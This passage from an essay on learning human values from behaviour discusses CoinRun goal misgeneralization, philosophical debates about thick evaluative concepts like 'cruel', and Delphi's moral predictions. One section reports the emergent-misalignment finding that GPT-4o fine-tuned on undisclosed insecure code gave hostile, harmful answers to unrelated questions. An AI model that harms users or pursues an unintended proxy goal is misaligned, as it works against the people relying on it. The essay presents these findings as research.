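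The choice of V can change which inputs are neighbours. Suppose one fruit differs from a pear by 1 unit of sweetness and another by 1.5 units of size. The first is closer. If E doubles the sweetness score and W halves it, the output is the same, but the first fruit is now 2 units away and the second is closer. Shi and colleagues show that under an idealised form of ordinary training, the starting values determine how much the representation stretches, and more data doesn't change this. A standard penalty on large weights removes the ambiguity, but the networks then agree because engineers gave them all the same penalty.

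### A coin at the end of the level

Similar representations matter to an observer of preferences only if they lead to similar predictions in new cases. Extensive training does not guarantee this, as experiments with the video game CoinRun show. The player starts on the left of each level and has to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that an agent trained on levels with the coin always at the far right generally ignored the coin when it was moved and ran to the end of the level.

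The example has the same structure as the fruit shop.

| | Fruit shop | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| The record | choices among local fruit | levels with the coin at the far right |
| Hypotheses that both fit it | "wants s" and "wants t" | "get the coin" and "go to the right" |
| Where the hypotheses differ | imported fruit | levels with the coin somewhere else |

In *CoinRun* (2023), Stuart Armstrong and colleagues describe the two goals as reward functions that are equal on every training level. They trained an agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, and more levels of the same kind could not have helped. In the test it got the coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for an agent that only moved and jumped to the right, which often got the coin because it was in the way.

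The agent mistakenly learned to "go to the right", which is an ordinary goal, not a gerrymandered one. It is also easier to learn than "get the coin" for an agent that only has to press the same few buttons, so a general preference for simplicity made the result worse from the designers' point of view. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. If so, the agent couldn't have the coin as its goal, just as a robot with only the features s and i couldn't represent a preference for t.

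More varied training helps considerably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes agents trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level, which later went for coins anywhere. This supports the hopeful view, because the training also fitted the goal "get the coin if it is in the last fifth of the level, and otherwise run to the end", and the agents didn't learn that more complicated rule. Once the data had shown that the coin mattered, their bias agreed with ours. But the designers still had to think of moving the coin, which they could do because they already knew which feature they cared about.

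For such cases, Armstrong proposes *concept extrapolation*, which means extending a goal learned in some situations to new ones. The learner keeps several reward functions that fit the training data and looks for new situations in which they disagree. It can then ask a person or act cautiously. In the fruit shop, for example, an assistant who had kept both "wants s" and "wants t" could offer the buyer both imports.

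This is sensible, and it doesn't require the learner to guess correctly the first time. But the learner needs features to construct the alternatives, and an assistant who also considered "wants s until day 21", "wants s until day 22" and so on would have a question for every day. Concept extrapolation therefore needs a way to pick out the differences worth asking about. In practice, asking for help can also come too late. Trinh and colleagues found that it improved an agent's performance in CoinRun, but that agents using methods based on their internal state asked only after they had made mistakes. An agent that doesn't represent the coin has no reason to notice that the coin has moved.

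### From insecure code to unrelated answers

Unlike the CoinRun agent, which was trained from scratch, a language model already has many features when it is trained on a new task, and these affect how it extends what it learns. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user was not told about. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, doing so about 20% of the time on eight selected questions. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class.

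The training examples fit both "write insecure code when someone asks for code" and "harm the user". The model's later answers fit the second, broader lesson better, at least sometimes. Nobody had expected this, and *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) notes that Betley and colleagues found it by accident.

Betley and colleagues suggested that the model had taken on a malicious persona, but said little about how. Other researchers have since compared a model's internal states when told to be evil and when told to be kind. They found that narrow training shifts the model along the difference between the two. A further explanation is that broad misalignment is easier to learn than misalignment confined to one task. The broad lesson would then be the simpler hypothesis in the model's own features, even though a programmer might find "write insecure code" a simpler description of the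 examples.

What a model learns from new examples seems to depend on its earlier training as well as on the examples. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted how badly models would answer each test question after narrow training, using only how the models represented the questions before that training.

Researchers have found the effect in several families of models and with several training methods, which suggests that separate models have learned a similar feature. But these models were all trained on a great deal of human writing, in which characters who secretly sabotage other people's work tend to be unpleasant in other ways too, so the models may have learned how people write about villains. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the measured size of the effect changes substantially when a different judge scores the same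 answers, and that researchers still dispute why such narrow training has such broad effects. It also proposes a test that covers eight kinds of bad behaviour and compares each harmful set of training examples with a similar harmless one.

### Separating the world's contribution from ours

Most of this evidence can't show whether the agreement comes from the world or from human beings. People took the photographs, wrote the captions and decided which inputs to compare. Engineers also copy successful architectures, and many aim to build systems that resemble people, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that separate networks have similar representations but rejects the inference from this to an underlying reality as unmotivated.

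An experiment could separate the two influences by independently varying what happens to fruit and how people write about it in simulated worlds. Sweetness would determine how fruit ripens and which animals eat it in half of the simulations, and t would do so in the other half. Within each half, some learners would read texts whose basic words were "sweet" and "imported", while others would read texts with single words for t and i. Every learner would then see choices among local fruit only and predict a choice between imports.

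| | Authors have a word for s | Authors have a word for t |
|---|---|---|
| **Sweetness affects what happens** | world and texts both favour s | world favours s, texts favour t |
| **t affects what happens** | world favours t, texts favour s | world and texts both favour t |

The cases in which the world and the texts conflict would be the most informative. If learners predicted the sweet import whenever sweetness affected what happened, regardless of the words in the texts, the feature would come from the world. If their predictions followed the words instead, the feature would come from us. Learners that predicted the sweet import in all four cases would have a bias of their own, and the experimenters could find out whether it came from the architecture by repeating the test with very different architectures. Comparing predictions would also avoid the dispute over how to measure the similarity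 of representations.

The studies described here do not vary the world and the descriptions separately in this way, although the models of molecules come closest to learning without human descriptions. Outside the simulator, an experiment could use cameras and chemical sensors that take readings at random times and places, so that nobody chooses what to record. A realist should expect learners trained on those readings to find many of the same features as learners trained on photographs and books. Someone who thinks the features come from human psychology should expect the learners trained on sensor readings to do well on sugar and temperature but badly on homes and promises.

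## Do evaluative concepts follow a pattern in the facts?

A learner trained only on sensor readings might predict what someone will pay for sugar but not when that person will feel cheated. People want fair wages and tactful friends, and most would hate to have been cruel. Philosophers call words like "cruel" and "tactful" *thick* because they both describe and evaluate, and they call words like "good" and "wrong" *thin*.

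Suppose Nora never does anything she considers cruel. If the actions she considers cruel follow a pattern that someone could state in descriptive terms, such as who is in pain and who caused it, an observer with enough descriptive features could find the pattern and predict her choices in new situations. If there is no such pattern, no set of descriptive features, however rich, will let the observer work out how her values apply to new cases. The observer would then need evaluative features too, as Hurley thought for other reasons.

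### McDowell on following a rule

John McDowell raised this possibility in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981). Non-cognitivists hold that moral judgements express attitudes instead of stating facts. McDowell took them to assume that calling an action "cruel" combines two separable parts, noticing some ordinary feature of the action and disapproving of it. If so, someone who didn't share the disapproval could still notice the feature.

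McDowell accepted that two actions can't differ in cruelty unless they differ in some descriptive respect, a principle known as *supervenience*. But he pointed out that cruel actions might have nothing descriptive in common. Someone who doesn't understand "cruel" may be unable to see why they belong together, however many of them we list in descriptive terms. Simon Blackburn called such a class *shapeless*.

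In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen quotes several examples from later writers. Margaret Little observes that kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, but causing pain during a spinal tap is not. Simon Kirchin describes a child who desperately wants some chocolate. Refusing to share it may be cruel, but it may be kind if the chocolate would rot her teeth, and sharing may still be kinder if someone has just hurt her feelings. It seems we could keep adding such details indefinitely. In *Shapelessness and the Thick*, Roberts (2011) therefore finds it implausible that an outsider could learn to mimic how people use an evaluative word without engaging with their evaluations.

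McDowell drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about rules. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learned to add 2 but writes 1000, 1004, 1008 and insists he is going on in the same way. Restating the rule doesn't settle the matter, as with Kripke's "quus", which comes from the same remarks. People agree on how to continue partly because they share training and reactions, including what Stanley Cavell called "routes of interest and feeling". McDowell thought that if even arithmetic depends on shared training and reactions, it is a prejudice to insist that "cruel" must follow a pattern visible to people who lack the relevant reactions. But as Marie McGinn explains, he rejected the idea that a community's responses determine the right answer in a new case.

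Väyrynen notes that McDowell claimed only to remove a prejudice, not to prove that evaluative words are shapeless. The strongest conclusion Väyrynen has seen anyone explicitly defend is that, for all we know, these words are shapeless. He replies that, for all we know, they are not.

Blackburn's *Reply* (1981) to McDowell accepted that the class might be shapeless but denied that this harms non-cognitivism. He compared cruelty with comedy. Nobody could describe what people find funny in a way that would guide someone without our sense of humour, yet amusement can still be a reaction rather than the detection of a special property. Human reactions are complicated, so very different things can set off the same one. Blomberg's *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument* (2007) likewise concludes that McDowell's argument assumes too much about what non-cognitivists must accept.

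Blackburn's reply also helps an observer of preferences. If cruel actions have only a shared reaction in common, the observer can study that reaction. An observer who can predict when Nora will wince doesn't need to find another feature that the actions share.

### Learning from finitely many cases

Nora learned the word "cruel" from a limited number of examples and now applies it to new actions, mostly in agreement with other people. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, argue that she could do this only if the examples had something in common that she could recognise. They start with how descriptive information changes our moral judgements. We hear that someone broke a promise and think it was wrong, change our minds when we learn that this saved a life, and judge it wrong again when we learn that many more people died as a result.

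The common element may be complicated. Suppose one game shares feature A with a second, which shares feature B with a third, which shares feature C with a fourth. No feature belongs to all four games, so they have what Wittgenstein called a *family resemblance*. But each has A, B or C, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith count this as a pattern. They say that without some pattern of this kind, the actions people call right would be a random mess, and it would be incredible that anyone applied the word consistently.

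*Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu, 2012) gives jade as a counterexample. Jewellers use one word for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemistry. Tsu thinks "jadeite or nephrite" is too trivial a description to count as a real pattern. That may be right if the question is whether morality has principles, but an observer still needs that description to predict what a jeweller will call jade.

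Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of *particularism* (the view that moral judgement doesn't depend on principles), has another answer, based on Eleanor Rosch's experiments on how people classify things. People take longer to identify a penguin as a bird than to identify a robin as one, which suggests that they compare new cases with typical ones instead of checking for a feature that all birds share. Nora could have learned "cruel" in the same way. John Horty's work on default reasoning suggests a related account, in which people learn rules such as "birds fly" and set them aside for exceptions such as penguins.

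These are good replies to the claim that all cruel actions must share a feature. But an outsider could also use typical cases or default rules, as long as descriptive features show which new cases are close to the typical ones. Forgetting to invite someone to a party has little obvious physical resemblance to kicking a dog. If only people who understand cruelty can see how the two are alike, the outsider again can't tell which cases are close, just as someone comparing Watanabe's swans and duckling can't tell which are more alike without knowing which properties count.

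Dancy argues for particularism mainly from *holism* about reasons, the view that a fact can count in favour of an action in one situation and against it in another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the fact that a remark is funny may be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason at all.

If holism is true, a robot that learns a weighted sum of features will indeed fail. Let f be 1 for a funny remark and 0 for a dull one, and let g be 1 at a funeral and 0 at a party. Suppose that being funny makes a remark better by 1 at a party and worse by 1 at a funeral. In a weighted sum of f and g, being funny always changes the total by the same amount, so no choice of weights works. But f − 2fg gives the right answers, because it equals 1 for a funny remark at a party, −1 for a funny remark at a funeral, and 0 for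 a dull remark at either. The robot can therefore handle this case if it considers pairs of features as well as single ones.

With 30 yes/no features, allowing for interactions between pairs means learning 465 weights instead of 30. If every combination of features could matter, there would be more than a billion. How hard evaluative words are to learn therefore depends on how many features interact, which holism alone doesn't determine. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that moral skill is possible only if a finite number of considerations matter and a finite number of others can cancel or reverse them in regular ways. Some particularists reply that the skill may be more modest and can fail in utterly novel circumstances. If so, Nora may not know what to say about such cases either, and an observer who can't predict her answer may not be missing anything.

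### Three claims about "cruel"

It is easy to slide between three different claims in this debate:

- *No definition:* no finite statement in descriptive terms picks out exactly the cruel actions.
- *No pattern:* cruel actions have no real descriptive similarity to one another.
- *No view from outside:* nobody can work out which new actions are cruel without sharing the evaluative outlook of people who use the word.

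Three classes unrelated to values show how these can differ. The last contains every whole number whose encrypted form, under a given secret key, ends in 0.

| Class | Is there a short definition in other terms? | Do all members share a real similarity? | Can an outsider learn it from examples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| jade | yes, "jadeite or nephrite" | no | yes |
| horses | philosophers have not found one | yes | yes |
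| the marked numbers | yes, for someone with the key | no | no, as far as anyone knows |

The pessimistic argument about preferences depends on the claim that an outsider cannot learn to recognise what an evaluative concept applies to. Children learn to recognise horses without a definition, and an outsider can learn to recognise jade although its instances lack a single real similarity. The marked numbers do follow a definite rule, but if the cipher is good, nobody without the key can do better than guess at the next one. So even if Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that cruel actions follow a pattern, an outsider might be unable to find it.

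There is another reason why an observer can set the other two claims aside. McDowell was interested in which actions really are cruel, and a whole community can be wrong about that. An observer who wants to predict Nora's choices only needs to know which actions *she* would consider cruel. Her verdicts come from a finite brain, so some finite description determines them, even if it is a description of the brain itself. Such a description would be useless as a list of features, but its existence means that her verdicts have a definition of some kind. (A friend who wants to help her may need more. If Nora would be grateful to hear that a joke she thought harmless was cruel, the friend has to know about cruelty as well as about Nora.)

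What it takes to share an outlook is less clear. Tsu describes an elderly man in China who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. Chinese observers recognise this as filial piety, while a foreigner might watch it several times without seeing why. The example is convincing if the foreigner only watches. But in the traditional story the man acts like a child so that his parents will not feel old, and a foreigner who learns this can start to predict what else would count as filial piety, whether or not they admire it. So an outsider doesn't seem to need to hold those values. More plausibly, an outsider needs some grasp of evaluation to begin with, which a foreigner has and someone who had learned only descriptive facts would not.

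Väyrynen gives a reason to doubt even this version. Philosophers who think evaluative words are shapeless usually point out that we can't say what all cruel actions have in common without using the word "cruel". Väyrynen replies that we have the same trouble with "red", "horse" and "painful", and perhaps with biologists' terms for parts of the body, since a structure can develop normally without a gene that usually helps to produce it. The difficulty therefore shows at most that we can't reduce cruelty to something else, which doesn't make values a special case.

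If "cruel" is like "horse" in this respect, a learner with enough examples should be able to learn it. But Väyrynen's argument doesn't show that "cruel" is as easy to learn as "horse". Horses look alike, but two cruel acts, such as kicking a dog and leaving someone off a guest list, may not.

### Machines that predict moral judgements

Roberts found it implausible that an outsider could mimic the use of evaluative words, and computer programs can now test this. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a language model called Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million human judgements about everyday situations. Delphi matched people's judgements on 92.8% of the examples from the collection that it had not seen. GPT-3, a general language model from 2020 without this training, matched them on 60.2%.

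Delphi also handled some of the shifts in context that particularists emphasise. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It gave a favourable verdict on helping a friend but not on helping a friend spread fake news. These results would be very surprising if each new detail could change the verdict in a way that no outsider could learn.

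The figure of 92.8% is hard to interpret. The test cases came from the same collection as the training cases, so, like a reward model's held-out comparisons or a record of choices among local fruit, they don't show how well the program would handle different kinds of cases. *A Word on Machine Ethics (2021)*, a reply to the project, adds that it is unclear how anyone could tell whether the collection is a representative sample of situations that call for moral judgement. The collection also mixes moral judgements with others, such as medical advice. Even "should I do my homework?" can be a question about someone's desires, their goals or the rules. A program could therefore score well overall and still apply "cruel" or "fair" poorly.

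Delphi's mistakes were easy to find once the public could type in anything. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi labelled spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children reasonable and spending $15,000 or even $15 million okay, and that its answer turned negative only at $15 billion. Visitors also got it to produce racist and sexist judgements. According to Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?*, it rated becoming a robot as bad but becoming a cyborg as acceptable. Jiang and colleagues themselves reported that it had trouble with unlawful acts, such as running a red light when in a hurry.

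People chose many of these examples because they were funny or shocking, so the examples are poor evidence of how often Delphi failed. They do suggest that it was less reliable on cases unlike those in its training. The robot and cyborg cases are weaker evidence than the Christmas presents, because people have no settled view about either of them.

Later language models did well without a special collection of moral judgements. Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in *Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?* (2023) that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. In 2025 Sarah Schröder and colleagues slightly reworded some of these scenarios in ways that greatly changed their meaning. For example, someone who had cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him". People's ratings changed much more than the models'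 did, so the earlier agreement probably depended partly on familiar wording. Newer models may handle such changes better.

### A learner without evaluative words

Even perfect predictions from these systems would not refute the claim that there is no view from outside, because none of them is an outsider. Before Delphi was trained on the Norm Bank, its underlying model had learned from a huge amount of ordinary text, in which people praise, blame, insult and forgive one another. The descriptions of the situations were not neutral either. "Helping a friend spread fake news" contains at least two words that already suggest a verdict. McDowell could say that Delphi learned to use evaluative words much as a child does, from people who already use them.

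If we assume that Delphi cares about nothing, its success counts against the stronger version of the claim, that someone has to care about cruelty to recognise it. But its success doesn't show that descriptive features are enough.

Researchers could test this by training a model on text with the evaluative language removed. They would then give it detailed descriptions of actions, covering who did what, what each person knew and what happened next, and put a meaningless symbol next to the actions that a group of people consider cruel. Using the symbol is fair because McDowell's outsider is also allowed to hear which actions people call cruel. The test cases would have to be of a new kind. For instance, a model shown only labelled examples about animals and families could be tested on examples from offices.

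The researchers would train a second model on text with an equal amount of neutral language removed, then give it the same examples. If it did much better than the first, the evaluative words would have supplied something the descriptions did not. Repeating the experiment with a word like "game", which is also hard to define, would test Väyrynen's suspicion that the difficulty is not specific to values. A failure by the first model would be weaker evidence than a success, because a better learner or more examples might still reveal the pattern.

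The hardest part would be deciding which words to remove. "Murder" and "steal" evaluate as well as describe, and "help" and "friend" do too, though more weakly. Deleting all such words might also remove facts about intentions that any description of cruelty needs.

The researchers would also have to decide whether to include people's reactions. That someone cried, or never spoke to the other person again, is a descriptive fact, but it is also a strong clue to how people judged the action. It would be best to run the test both with and without reactions. If the model could learn "cruel" only when reactions were included, cruelty would be like Blackburn's example of comedy, and an observer would have to study people's responses to actions, as well as the actions themselves, to predict Nora's choices.
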